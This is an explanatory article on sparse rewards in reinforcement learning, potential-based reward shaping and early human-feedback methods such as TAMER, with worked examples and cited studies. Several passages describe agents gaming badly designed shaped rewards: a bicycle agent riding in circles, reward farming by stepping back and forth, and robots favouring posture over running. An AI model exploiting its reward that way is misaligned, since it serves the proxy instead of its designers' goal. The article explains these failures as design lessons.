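# Human feedback on intermediate steps as shaped reward, and when it trains better game-playing agents than the game's own score

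## How an agent learns from reward, and why rare rewards slow it down

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. Researchers have long tested it on games, because a game's score can serve as the reward. But many games give points rarely, or only at the end, and an agent that trains on such a score learns slowly or not at all. To address this, researchers have had people watch short stretches of play and judge which ones look like progress. The agent trains on those judgements, either alongside the score or in place of it. In a few experiments, agents that trained on judgements scored higher than agents that trained on the score. This is surprising, because the score was also the measure of success, and explaining it requires some knowledge of how a learning algorithm uses reward.

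### A corridor with two moves

*Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) uses a game called Blind Cliffwalk, which is small enough to work through by hand. In a version with a ten-step corridor, the agent starts at one end and chooses between a correct move and a wrong one at each step. The correct move takes it one place forward, and the wrong move ends the attempt, as if the agent had walked off a cliff. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the far end and no reward for anything else. It has to learn the correct move at each place separately, because what it learns at one place doesn't carry over to the next.

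Each place is a *state*, each move an *action*, and each attempt, from the start to a fall or to the prize, an *episode*. The *reward* is the number the game gives after an action, which here is 0 except after the tenth correct move. The rewards of an episode add up to its *return*. Most methods *discount* later rewards by multiplying them by a number a little below 1, usually written γ, once for every step of delay. With γ at 0.99, the prize at the end of the corridor counts for 0.99⁹, or about 0.91, when the agent makes its first move.

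The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, usually a set of probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. The *value function* gives that expected sum from a particular state under a particular policy. If an agent tosses a coin at every place and rewards are not discounted, the value at the last place is 1/2, because the agent has an even chance of the prize. At the start the value is only 1/1,024, because the agent needs ten lucky tosses in a row.

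The *advantage* of an action is how much better or worse it is than the policy's average from that state. When the coin-tosser is at the last place, the correct move raises the chance of the prize from 1/2 to 1, so its advantage is 1/2. At the start, the correct move raises the chance only from 1/1,024 to 1/512, so its advantage is 1/1,024. The last move's advantage is 512 times as large as the first's, even though both moves are equally necessary.

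The advantage can instead be measured against a perfect policy. A perfect player has a value of 1 at every place. The correct move has an *optimal advantage* of 0, because a perfect player would make it anyway, and the wrong move has one of −1, whether it comes at the first place or the tenth. An agent that starts out choosing moves at random doesn't know these advantages, but a person who already knows the way through the corridor does.

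### What the algorithm does with a reward

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy is a function with adjustable numbers θ, typically the weights of a neural network, and after each episode the method changes them by

change in θ = α · Σₜ Aₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action the agent took at step t. The gradient term is the direction to move θ to make that action more likely, α sets the size of the move, and Aₜ measures how well things turned out. In REINFORCE, the oldest method of this kind, Aₜ is the return of the whole episode. Later versions subtract an estimate of the state's value from the return, which makes Aₜ an estimate of the advantage, so an action gets little credit for a win that was already expected. A positive Aₜ makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero leaves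 the policy unchanged.

Q-learning keeps a running estimate, Q(s, a), of the return that follows from taking action a in state s and playing as well as possible afterwards. The agent then mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. After each step, which brings a reward r and a new state s′, the method corrects the old estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · ( r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

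The part in parentheses is the error, the gap between the old estimate and a fresh one that combines the latest reward with the best available estimate for everything after it. The effect of a reward therefore spreads backwards one step at a time. If the agent updates each step only once, when it happens, its first success in the corridor raises the estimate for the tenth move only. The estimate for the ninth move rises the next time the agent makes that move, even if the agent then falls. The estimate for the eighth rises on a later attempt, and so on, so the effect takes at least nine further attempts to reach the opening move. Practical systems store their experience and go over it many times, which helps a good deal. Schaul and colleagues compared two Q-learning agents that used the same stored experience from the corridor, and found that replaying the steps in a well-chosen order, instead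 of at random, brought an exponential speed-up. But the stored experience must already include a success.

### Finding a reward at all

The coin-tosser succeeds on average once in 1,024 episodes in a ten-step corridor and once in 1,048,576 in a twenty-step corridor, because each added step halves the chance. Until the first success, neither method learns. Every return is zero, so the simplest policy-gradient update multiplies every push by zero. In Q-learning, if the estimates start at zero, the error is also zero because the reward and all the estimates are zero. Schaul and colleagues, whose method replays the steps with the largest errors first, note in a footnote that when estimates start at zero, steps without reward appear to have no error and go to the bottom of the queue.

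Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects keys and treasure in a series of chambers, is the standard example of this problem in a real game. To reach the first key, the player must climb down a ladder, cross by a rope, climb down another ladder, jump over a skull and climb up a third ladder. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) multiply the chances of completing these five tasks to get the chance of reaching the key, and estimate that random play earns about one reward in half a million steps. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) cites a result in which DQN, a method that combined Q-learning with a deep neural network and learned many other Atari games well, scored 0 on this game after 200 million frames of play.

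The number of attempts needed depends on how the player learns from failure as well as on the reward. Suppose a player in the ten-step corridor remembers every fall and never repeats a wrong move at the same place. Each failed attempt rules out one of the ten wrong moves, so this player reaches the prize by the eleventh attempt. The coin-tosser needs about a thousand attempts at the same game with the same reward.

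Researchers study this gap with a puzzle called Deep Sea. The agent starts in the top left corner of a square grid and drops one row with every step, moving one column left or right. It reaches the treasure only if it moves right every time. With 50 rows, random play would need about 2⁵⁰ episodes, roughly a quadrillion. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) describes an algorithm that needs at most 50, and about half that on average, because each episode establishes the correct move in at least one more cell. By the paper's own account, the algorithm suits only this puzzle, and general methods that explore so thoroughly are much harder to build. Still, it shows that one learner may easily find a reward that another would almost never reach, so any claim that some other signal "beats the score" has to be judged for a particular learner.

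Deep Sea also shows that frequent rewards are useful only if they lead the agent toward the best policy. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which includes the puzzle in a set of standard tests, notes that the small rewards along the way lead the agent away from that policy. Moves toward the treasure carry a small penalty, so an agent that seeks the nearest gain turns left and never finds the treasure. Researchers still use the test in much the same form. In *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026), for example, the treasure is worth 1 and the best possible return is 0.99.

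Salimans and Chen avoided this search without changing the reward. They started the agent at the last place in the corridor, where one correct move wins. Once it had learned that move, they moved the starting point back one place, and they repeated this until the agent started from the beginning. If a learner needs about N steps for each of N places, it needs about N² in total, compared with 2ᴺ when it always starts from the beginning. Their experiments with a standard policy-gradient learner, run with 20 different random seeds, matched both growth rates. For Montezuma's Revenge, they took the starting points from a single recording of a person who scored 71,500. The agent trained on the game's own score for about 50 billion frames and reached 74,500.

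This is fairly good evidence that the score in Montezuma's Revenge was adequate for training once the agent could reach it. However, the method needs a game that the experimenter can restart from any saved moment, and Salimans and Chen report that it worked much less well on two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall. It also used human knowledge, since the recording provided positions on the way to a high score. That knowledge entered through the starting positions, whereas a judge of short stretches of play would add it through the reward.

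### One result for a hundred actions

Now suppose the agent does reach rewards, but each one arrives long after the actions that earned it. For example, a game might last 100 actions and end in a win, worth +1, or a loss, worth −1. REINFORCE multiplies the update for every action by this same result, so if the agent blundered at action 30 but won because of a fine move at action 70, both actions become more likely. Working out which earlier actions caused a later reward is the problem of *credit assignment*. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and van Hasselt, 2023) describes it as learning, from a finite amount of experience, how much an action influences an outcome, and adds that the mathematical nature of "credit" remains poorly understood.

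An agent can learn by making every action in a game more likely after a win and less likely after a loss, whether or not the action helped. With unlimited games this would work, because good moves turn up more often in wins and blunders more often in losses, so the undeserved adjustments cancel out. With a limited number of games they cancel only partly, and the agent learns from a good deal of noise. As a rough guide, if all 100 actions in a game contribute equally and independently to the result, each accounts for a hundredth of its variation, and the number of games needed to detect the effect of a single action grows about in proportion to the length of the game. Learning is therefore slow, but the number of games needed grows far more slowly than if it doubled with every action.

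A good value function would remove much of the noise. If the expected result falls from 0.6 to 0.2 after action 30, the drop reveals the blunder, whatever happens later. But the agent has to learn the value function from the same late results. *Learning-Guided Sparsification of Dynamic Graphs in Robotic Exploration* (2026) describes a practical case in which a robot explores an unknown space and a learned model decides which parts of its map to prune. Success depends mainly on how much of the space the robot has covered by the end. The researchers added small rewards for the knowledge gained at each step, a form of reward shaping. They write that this did not fully solve the problem but was critical in enabling the model to learn a value function at all.

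Finding rewards and assigning credit for them are hard to separate in practice. *MIRA* (2026) distinguishes sparse rewards, which are zero until the agent reaches a goal, from delayed rewards, which reflect an action only several steps later. With either kind, the agent has to work out which actions contributed to the outcome. The paper ties this problem closely to exploration, because an agent that explores a large space at random seldom finds an informative step. *SpikeCredit* (2026) still calls sparse rewards a fundamental challenge, because a weak signal hampers exploration and information about the reward has to travel back over long stretches of time.

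### A model that pulls the two apart

*Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, November 2026) examines which of two kinds of sparse reward slows learning more, using a model simple enough to solve with pencil and paper. A reward is *spatially* sparse when few actions earn it and *temporally* sparse when it comes only after a sequence of actions. In the model, an agent has to catch a target. It observes some cues about where the target is heading, then picks a velocity for each of M time steps, and the velocities add up to a final position. The return is a reward minus a small penalty for effort. The reward is high if the agent ends up very close to the target and falls to almost nothing further away, while the penalty grows with the square of the velocities. The agent learns by REINFORCE and explores by adding a fixed amount of random noise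 to its velocities.

In the simplest case, without cues and with a fixed target, everything hangs on where the agent starts. If its average endpoint lies near the target, it hits often and the error shrinks exponentially fast. If the endpoint lies far off, the agent hardly ever collects the reward, and the learning time is approximately

t ≈ C · exp(d²/2) / d²

where d is the initial distance from the target and C does not depend on it. The unit of distance is the effective size of the target, which combines the width of the rewarded zone with the spread of the agent's exploration. By this formula, starting four units away instead of three makes learning about 19 times as long, and going from four to five multiplies the time by another 58 or so. The time also grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions.

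The number of time steps, by contrast, made no difference in the mathematics or in simulations with 500 random seeds. Rewarding the agent only at the end had a milder effect. The agent first learned to reach the target, then straightened its path. This is because the reward bump depends only on the endpoint, so only the effort penalty, a much weaker signal, distinguishes a straight path from a crooked one. Vastola and Rajan conclude that spatial sparsity is the bottleneck and that temporal sparsity only somewhat slows learning.

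This differs from the corridor, where every added step doubles the wait, because an added step has a different effect in each game. In the pursuit model only the sum of the velocities matters, so the agent can make up at one step for an error at another, and dividing the time into more steps doesn't change the distance to the target. In the corridor each added step is another chance to fall, so a smaller share of all possible action sequences leads to the prize. That share seems to produce the exponential wait in both games.

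There is some reason to trust the result about distance more than the result about time. Learning time depends so little on the number of steps partly because of how the model is set up. Vastola and Rajan multiply the learning rate by the number of steps, M, and scale the starting policies so that the typical distance to the target does not change with M. Without the larger learning rate, their equations would give a learning time that rises in proportion to M, which is still far from exponential. Their treatment of noise matters more. To get equations they can solve, they assume a vast number of episodes and tiny updates, so that every update equals its average and has no variance. But noise in the updates is most of the reason it is hard to credit 100 actions with one result. A model without that noise can show that late rewards don't create an exponential barrier of their own, but it can't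 show how much they slow an agent with a limited number of games.

Other simplifications have the same effect. The agent chooses all its velocities before it moves ("open loop" in control engineering), whereas in most games an early action affects which situations come up later. The policy is linear, and each time step has its own parameters, so nothing the agent learns about one step carries over to another. Vastola and Rajan acknowledge these limits and claim only to offer a setting in which questions about sparse rewards are easier to study.

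They also look at ways to avoid the exponential slowdown. If the agent explores more widely when it is far from the target and less as it gets closer, the learning time grows with the cube of the initial distance instead of exponentially. But in their formula, the ideal amount of exploration depends on the target's direction and distance, which the agent doesn't yet know. Strong variation in the cues and the target from one episode to the next can also help, without this adjustment. It makes the agent's responses to the cues drift temporarily from their correct values, so its endpoints spread out and it hits the target more often by accident. Under the model's assumptions, this also makes the slowdown polynomial.

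### From a single result to points every second

Games differ in how often their scores reward an agent. Batra's lecture slides for a Georgia Tech course give two examples. In Go, the reward is 1 for a win at the end and 0 otherwise, while in Atari games it is the change in score at each time step. Atari games also vary widely. In some, points come every second or so, while in Montezuma's Revenge the score can change at any step but never does for most agents. Pong lies in between, with a point whenever one side misses the ball, some time after the stroke that decided the rally.

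A game's place on this range describes how often its score rewards the agent. It doesn't show whether those rewards encourage good play, which the small rewards in Deep Sea do not, or whether an agent that explored better could have learned from the score alone. All three matter in the racing game Enduro, where in 2017 people's judgements of short clips trained a better driver than the score did with the same learning algorithm. A person who sees a car pull up behind its rivals can approve of the driving before it earns any points, and so reward progress that the agent would otherwise need a lot of luck to discover. But that person may also misjudge what leads to a high score, or reward something that only looks like progress.

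## Reward shaping from 1998 to 2003, and how to speed up learning without changing the goal

*Reward shaping* means rewarding an agent for partial progress. The term comes from behavioural psychology, where trainers reward an animal for rough attempts at a trick before it can do the whole trick. In the best-known early failure, described in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), an agent had to keep a simulated bicycle upright while riding it to a particular place. The agent learned by Sarsa(λ), a close relative of Q-learning. In the first experiments, it received a reward for riding toward the goal but no penalty for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it collected rewards on the half of each circle that led toward the goal and lost nothing on the other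 half.

Randløv and Alstrøm did eventually get their bicycle to the goal. The agent had learned to circle because their reward function rewarded circling. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) still cites the bicycle as typical of a period when shaping changed the best policy in ways nobody had predicted.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, show the failure with a small example. An agent moves along a short line of positions toward a goal worth 100. Each step gives a reward of −1, and later rewards are not discounted. The designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step toward the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so the pair earns 1. An agent that moves back and forth for long enough will earn more than it could from any trip to the goal.

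### Paying for changes in potential

A designer who adds a shaping reward F to a game's own reward R gives the agent a new problem, and hopes that the best policy for the new problem is also the best for the old one. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of F for which this always holds. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which would normally be higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from s to a new state s′, it receives, on top of the game's reward,

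F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the same discount that the agent applies to later rewards. The agent earns something by moving to a state of higher potential and pays when it moves back. For the bicycle, the potential might be a number that rises as the distance to the goal shrinks. Leaving the discount aside, the approaching half of a circle would earn exactly as much as the retreating half would cost.

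The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose an agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, and write Φ₀ for the potential of s₀ and so on. With later payments discounted, its shaping rewards add up to

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, making this a telescoping sum. After N steps, the total is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), whatever route the agent took. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) compare this to a physical force field in which the energy needed for a journey depends only on where it starts and ends. If the episode never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀), which the agent can't affect because it doesn't choose its starting state. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so the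 policy that was best before is still the best.

Shaping also preserves the ranking of all the other policies. Klassen notes that the value of any policy in state s falls by exactly Φ(s), so a policy that was 5 points short of the best is still 5 points short. The expected return from every action in state s also falls by Φ(s), so the differences between actions, which are the advantages, don't change.

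### Where an episode ends

Most games end, so the term γᴺΦ(s_N) doesn't vanish. It depends on where and when the episode stops, which the agent can influence. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which one action leads to an ending worth 0 and another to an ending worth 100. A careless designer gives the first ending a potential of 1,000, the second a potential of 10, and the state before them 0. With shaping, the first action returns 1,000γ and the second returns 100 + 10γ. The agent therefore prefers the worthless ending whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, which includes practically every discount factor in use.

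The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. The last step then subtracts the full potential of the state the agent leaves, which cancels the shaping reward it had built up on the way. Grześ had earlier proposed dropping the shaping reward on the last step, but this doesn't help, because potentials can be just as misleading one step before the end. If the experimenter stops an episode after a fixed number of steps, the state in which it stops also gets a potential of zero, even though the same state keeps its usual potential in an episode that continues.

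With this rule, the shaping rewards of a complete episode add up to −Φ(s₀). Two potentials that give the start the same number therefore can't be told apart from the totals of complete episodes that begin there. This matters for rewards learned from people's comparisons. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that comparisons of whole episodes can't settle how much potential shaping a reward contains, whereas comparisons of fragments can. Their proof assumes unlimited data and a particular model of how judges make mistakes.

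### Five states in a row

Ng and colleagues' theorem holds for any potential, including a useless one. An example with five states in a row, S0 to S4, shows what a good one does. The agent can move one place forward or back, entering S4 earns a prize of 1 and ends the episode, and γ is 0.9. A perfect player's value is 1 at S3, because the next move wins the prize. It is 0.9 at S2, 0.81 at S1 and 0.729 at S0. The designer can use these optimal values as the potential, with 0 at S4. The agent then receives the following rewards, which include the prize.

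| State | Potential | Reward for a step forward | Reward for a step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | 0.729 | 0 | (no such step) |
| S1 | 0.81 | 0 | −0.154 |
| S2 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.171 |
| S3 | 1 | 0 | −0.19 |

A step from S1 to S2, for example, earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81, which is 0, and a step from S1 to S0 earns 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81, or −0.154. The last step earns the goal reward of 1 minus a potential of 1, which is also 0. Every correct move therefore earns 0, and every wrong move immediately earns a negative reward. These shaped rewards are the optimal advantages. An agent that considered only its next reward would play perfectly, whereas without shaping it learns nothing until it first reaches S4 by chance.

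*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work in which a team computed a value function for a pole-balancing cart in simulation, then used it to shape the reward for learning on real hardware. With this shaping, the learner could consider only the immediate reward. When the value function was too inaccurate, the team had to make the learner take later rewards into account again.

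If a plain bonus of 0.5 for every step forward replaces the potential, with no penalty for a step back, the best policy never finishes, as in the bicycle example. At S3, finishing earns 1.5. Stepping back to S2 earns nothing, but returning to S3 one step later earns 0.5, which is worth 0.45 after discounting. Each further round trip is worth 0.81 times the one before, so stepping back and forth forever earns 0.45 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.37.

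A bonus below about 0.27 would have been safe, because finishing would then yield more reward than going back and forth. But if γ is 0.99, later rounds are discounted so little that the limit drops to about 0.02. A designer therefore can't tell whether a bonus is safe from its size alone.

### What "the only safe form" means

Ng and colleagues also prove that the potential form is necessary for this guarantee, a result that is easy to misread. It doesn't mean that every other bonus does damage. A bonus of 0.2 leaves the best policy in the five-state chain alone, and no potential could reproduce it, because it pays for a round trip that ends where it began. The result is about what a designer can promise in advance. For any added reward that isn't a difference of potentials, there is some game with the same states and actions in which that addition makes a worse policy optimal. (Multiplying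 all the rewards by a positive number is also safe, but this adds nothing to them.)

A designer usually knows something about the game, for instance that a piece can't jump across the board. Jenner and colleagues show that even when such knowledge rules out some transitions, potential shaping is often still the only addition to the reward that is guaranteed to be safe. This holds as long as, wherever a state could lead to two different next states, the games not ruled out include one in which the agent can choose between them.

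When the game is fixed and fully known, a much wider class of reward changes preserves the best policies. Skalse and colleagues describe all of them. The new reward only has to give every originally optimal action the highest expected return in its state, and every other action less. The bonus of 0.2 meets that test in the chain. But to check this, the designer has to know which actions are optimal, and a designer who knew that would have little need for a learning agent. The potential form is useful because designers can apply it without knowing the optimal actions.

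### Guessing the potential

The optimal value function makes an ideal potential, but it is what the agent is trying to learn, so Ng and colleagues proposed using rough estimates of it, which Klassen's slides explain in detail. In their first test, the agent crosses a square grid from one corner to the other, and each step gives a reward of -1. A move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. An agent that always heads for the goal should get about 0.8 of a square closer per step, so they estimated the value as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. They also tried half of this number, which is clearly a wrong estimate but still doesn't change the optimal policy when used as a potential.

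The second test is closer to a game with stages. The agent has to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, which makes five subgoals. If the whole trip takes about t steps and the agent has reached n subgoals, the estimate is −t · (5 − n − 0.5)/5. With t at 40, it starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag. The agent receives a bonus of 8 for each flag and nothing for moving around between flags. It can't collect the same bonus twice, because the state includes the number of flags it already has.

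According to Jeon and colleagues, later studies consistently found that potentials greatly speed up learning in grids and other simple problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. But in such problems, a person can write a decent estimate of a state's value in one line.

### A head start for Q-learning

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed what potential shaping does inside a Q-learning agent. Take two agents. The first starts with some table of estimates Q(s, a) and receives shaping rewards. The second receives none, but its table starts with Φ(s) added to every estimate for state s. Suppose that both go through the same experience, a move from s to s′ with reward r. The first agent's error is

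r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and the second agent's error is

r + γ · max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

Φ(s′) is the same for every action in s′, so it can come out of the maximum, and the two errors are equal. Both agents therefore change their tables by the same amount at the first step, and likewise at every later step. The tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state. Nearly all the usual ways of choosing an action depend only on the differences between the actions' values, so the two agents also behave alike.

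Shaping of this kind therefore gives the agent a head start. The agent learns as if it had begun with an estimate of how good each state is, which experience then corrects. Its goal stays the same, because the second agent's rewards have not changed. For games with a manageable number of states, Wiewiora advised skipping the shaping rewards and filling in the table instead. Agents with neural networks have no such table, and Wiewiora left open whether shaping could offer them something more.

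The equivalence also shows that a potential can do harm. Wiewiora warns that an agent may need exponential time to find a goal if its estimates start too low, while estimates that start too high lead it there in polynomial time if the environment has no randomness. The ten-step corridor from the previous section shows both effects. A perfect player's value there is 1 at every place, so let the potential be 1 everywhere, and 0 once the attempt is over. A Q-learning agent with this shaping learns as if its estimate for every move had started at 1. When it falls, its estimate for that move drops below 1 and its estimate for the other move stays the same, so it doesn't repeat the mistake. It reaches the prize by the eleventh attempt, like the player who remembers every fall.

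If the potential is −1 instead, the best policy is still to walk to the prize. But a fall now earns +1 immediately, because the agent moves from a state of potential −1 to one of 0. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate will fall once and then choose the same fall again whenever it returns to that place. Only random exploration can break this pattern. The obvious potential for many tasks, the negative of the distance to the goal, has the same defect in any game where the player can die on the way.

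The successful version uses a potential of 1 everywhere, which contains no information about where the prize is or which move is correct. It cuts the coin-tosser's thousand or so attempts to eleven just by making every untried move look attractive. So when a shaped agent learns faster, the shaping may have guided it toward the goal or only made up for poor exploration.

The benefit also depends on how the agent uses its rewards. The original form of REINFORCE uses only whole-episode returns, and shaping changes all returns from the same start by the same constant. With a potential of 1 in the corridor, an attempt that ends in a fall at the ninth place returns −1, and so does one that ends at the first, so the return doesn't reflect the progress in between. Potential shaping helps agents that learn from rewards before the episode ends, as in Q-learning and the later policy-gradient methods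 that combine the next few rewards with an estimate of what follows.

### How much a rough estimate can save

The 1999 theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal, but not how much it speeds up learning. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) tried to quantify the speedup in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*. They started with UCBVI, an algorithm that explores by adding a bonus for actions it has seldom tried, and gave it a rough estimate of each state's optimal value, which may be wrong by up to some factor β. The modified algorithm shrinks the exploration bonus in states with low estimated values and caps the value of every state at β times its estimate.

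The second change lets the agent stop exploring whole regions. Once it has tried an action often enough to see that even the most optimistic estimate of what follows is worse than the best alternative, it stops taking that action and no longer visits states it could reach only that way. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a maze in which the agent starts in the middle and the goal lies on one side. Guidance lets the agent skip half of the maze, whereas it would otherwise have to explore nearly all of it.

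They measure learning by regret, which here is the return that the agent loses over all its episodes because it doesn't yet play optimally. The main term in their upper limit on regret grows with the square root of the product of the number of remaining states and the number of episodes. By that formula, halving the number of states halves the number of episodes needed to bring the average loss per episode down to a given level. A good estimate also lowers the limit for long games. In the standard analysis, the main term grows with the square of the episode's length. A good estimate replaces one of those two factors of length with the largest value that the estimate allows, which is far smaller in a game with a single reward of 1.

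In simulated mazes, the algorithm with both changes had the lowest regret, usually followed by the version that only capped the values. The estimate helped a lot in a double corridor, where the agent starts in the middle and exploring one side is a waste of time, but much less in a single corridor, where there is only one way to go. Errors in the estimate by a factor of up to 1.5 made little difference in one test, but very large errors slowed learning. Poor estimates did more harm in corridors, where few paths lead to the goal, than in an open grid.

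These results concern how useful a rough value estimate is more than shaping as Ng and colleagues defined it, because the algorithm never adds the estimate to the reward. Its guarantee is also weaker. If the estimate for a good state is too low by more than the factor β, the cap can rule out the best route, whereas a bad potential can only delay the agent in finding it. To avoid setting β by hand, Gupta and colleagues had the algorithm choose among several values as it learned, which worked about as well, provided β was moderate. They say that practitioners seldom use potentials and mostly write shaping rewards by hand, without any guarantee.

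### Faster learning or a better policy

If the game score is the measure of success, the best policy under a shaping reward can't outscore the best policy under the score itself. So when an agent with shaping ends up ahead, the agent without it must have failed to find the best policy for its own reward. It may have needed more training, or it may have settled on a policy that no small change would improve, in which case more training won't help. Training both agents for longer and checking whether their scores meet can distinguish the two cases.

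In one recent experiment they did. Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to line up a crystal in an X-ray beam. The agent sees the pattern of spots that the crystal scatters onto a detector, and turns the crystal by up to ten degrees about each of two axes. An episode succeeds when the crystal is within five degrees of a symmetry axis. The shaped reward at step t was

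100 · (dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) / (d₀ · √t)

where dₜ is the angle left to the nearest target after that step, with another 100 for success. For comparison, they trained agents with a reward of −1 per step and the same 100 at the end. They ran each version with five random seeds on a cubic crystal. The agents with the plainer reward learned more slowly, but by the end of training they performed just as well.

The shaped reward isn't strictly a difference of potentials, because of the factor √t and the missing discount. But it penalises the agent for moving away from the target and rewards progress most in the first few steps, so it favours the quick alignment that the experimenters wanted and gives the agent no reason to circle. The result fits the theory, but the task was an easy case for the plainer reward. A cubic crystal has several equivalent axes, and a five-degree tolerance makes each a fairly large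 target, so an agent that turns the crystal at random will presumably hit one now and then. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that is "only slower" may never reach the goal within an affordable training run.

In an older and harder test, Jeon and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid robot to run at a commanded speed and turning rate. The basic reward covered those commands and included penalties for falling, jerky movement and strained joints. Shaping terms rewarded an upright torso, a body height of 60 centimetres and straight, symmetrical legs. One group of robots received these terms directly, as extra reward at every step for being in a good posture. A second group received them as potentials, so that only changes in posture earned the extra reward, and a third had the basic reward alone. Each group trained ten times, with 4,096 simulated robots in parallel.

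All three reached similar returns on the basic reward. The potentials raised the return and sped up learning only slightly, much less than the studies in simple grids had suggested. But their runs varied less, with a variance of 0.946, against 1.905 for the direct terms and 2.025 for the basic reward. The potentials were also far easier to tune, since multiplying their weights by as much as ten made little difference. When the researchers did the same to a direct term, the robots perfected their posture at the expense of running. The term for an upright torso did the most harm, because a runner has to lean.

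In this experiment, Jeon and colleagues left the discount out of the theorem's formula because it made training unstable, and used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the shaping reward. A likely reason for the instability is that the robot acts 100 times a second, so its posture barely changes from one step to the next. With γ at 0.99, an improvement in potential from 0.9 to 0.905 earns 0.99 × 0.905 − 0.9, which is slightly below zero, so the agent is penalized for improving. Every alternative carries a similar penalty, so in theory this changes nothing, but it may still disrupt the training of a neural network. Leaving out the discount amounts to adding a direct bonus of (1 − γ) · Φ(s′), a hundredth of the potential, at each step. The group with direct terms received between one and five times the potential, so the departure from the theorem was small by comparison.

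The robots' gaits differed more than their returns did. Robots trained with the basic reward alone tended to run with their legs turned inward, and they often fell in fast turns. Jeon and colleagues suspect that this stance helped the robots stay upright early in training and that they never unlearned it. Both kinds of shaping prevented this habit and so changed how the robots ran at the end of training, even though in principle the potentials hardly changed which way of running was best.

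## People rewarding agents by hand, 2006 to 2020

The designers of the bicycle and humanoid experiments wrote their shaping rewards before training began. Other researchers had a person watch the agent and reward it by hand as it learned. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, studied how people do this by asking 18 volunteers to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie was an ordinary Q-learning agent in a kitchen with about 10,000 possible states. At any moment a trainer could use the mouse to send a reward between −1 and 1 and attach it to an object, such as the bowl. The learning algorithm ignored the object, but the choice showed what the trainer had in mind.

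The instructions described these rewards as feedback, but many trainers also used them to tell Sophie what to do next. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf in front of her. She hadn't done anything with it yet, so they must have wanted her to pick it up. But Q-learning credits a reward to the action the agent has just taken. If Sophie had just turned toward the shelf, the reward was credited to the turn instead of to picking up the object. In a companion paper, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) modified the robot so that trainers could guide its next action, and a second group of users got significantly better results on several measures.

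The trainers also gave mostly positive rewards, 69.8% on average. Most favoured praise even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still acting mostly at random. All but one taught her the task anyway.

### TAMER and the meaning of a button press

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argued that a person's approval differs from a game's reward because a trainer who approves of a move has usually already considered where it leads. Their method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), therefore does no long-term planning. The agent never uses the game score. It learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts how much the trainer would approve of action a in state s, and takes the action with the highest prediction.

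When the trainer sends a signal h, the agent compares h with its own prediction and adjusts the function to reduce the error. When no signal comes, the agent leaves the function unchanged, because the trainer may not be watching. In most cases the agent needs no separate method of exploration, because if the trainer keeps punishing an action, the predicted approval for that action eventually falls below that of another, and the agent tries the other one instead.

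In fast games it is unclear which action the trainer meant. TAMER spreads each signal over recent steps, giving each step a credit equal to the probability that the trainer was responding to it. In Mountain Car, one of the two test games, a weak car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb out. The agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that trainers react after 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, with every delay in that range equally likely. A step that falls entirely within this window gets 0.15/0.4 of the credit, or 37.5%. TAMER still has to assign credit, but over about half a second of play instead of a whole game.

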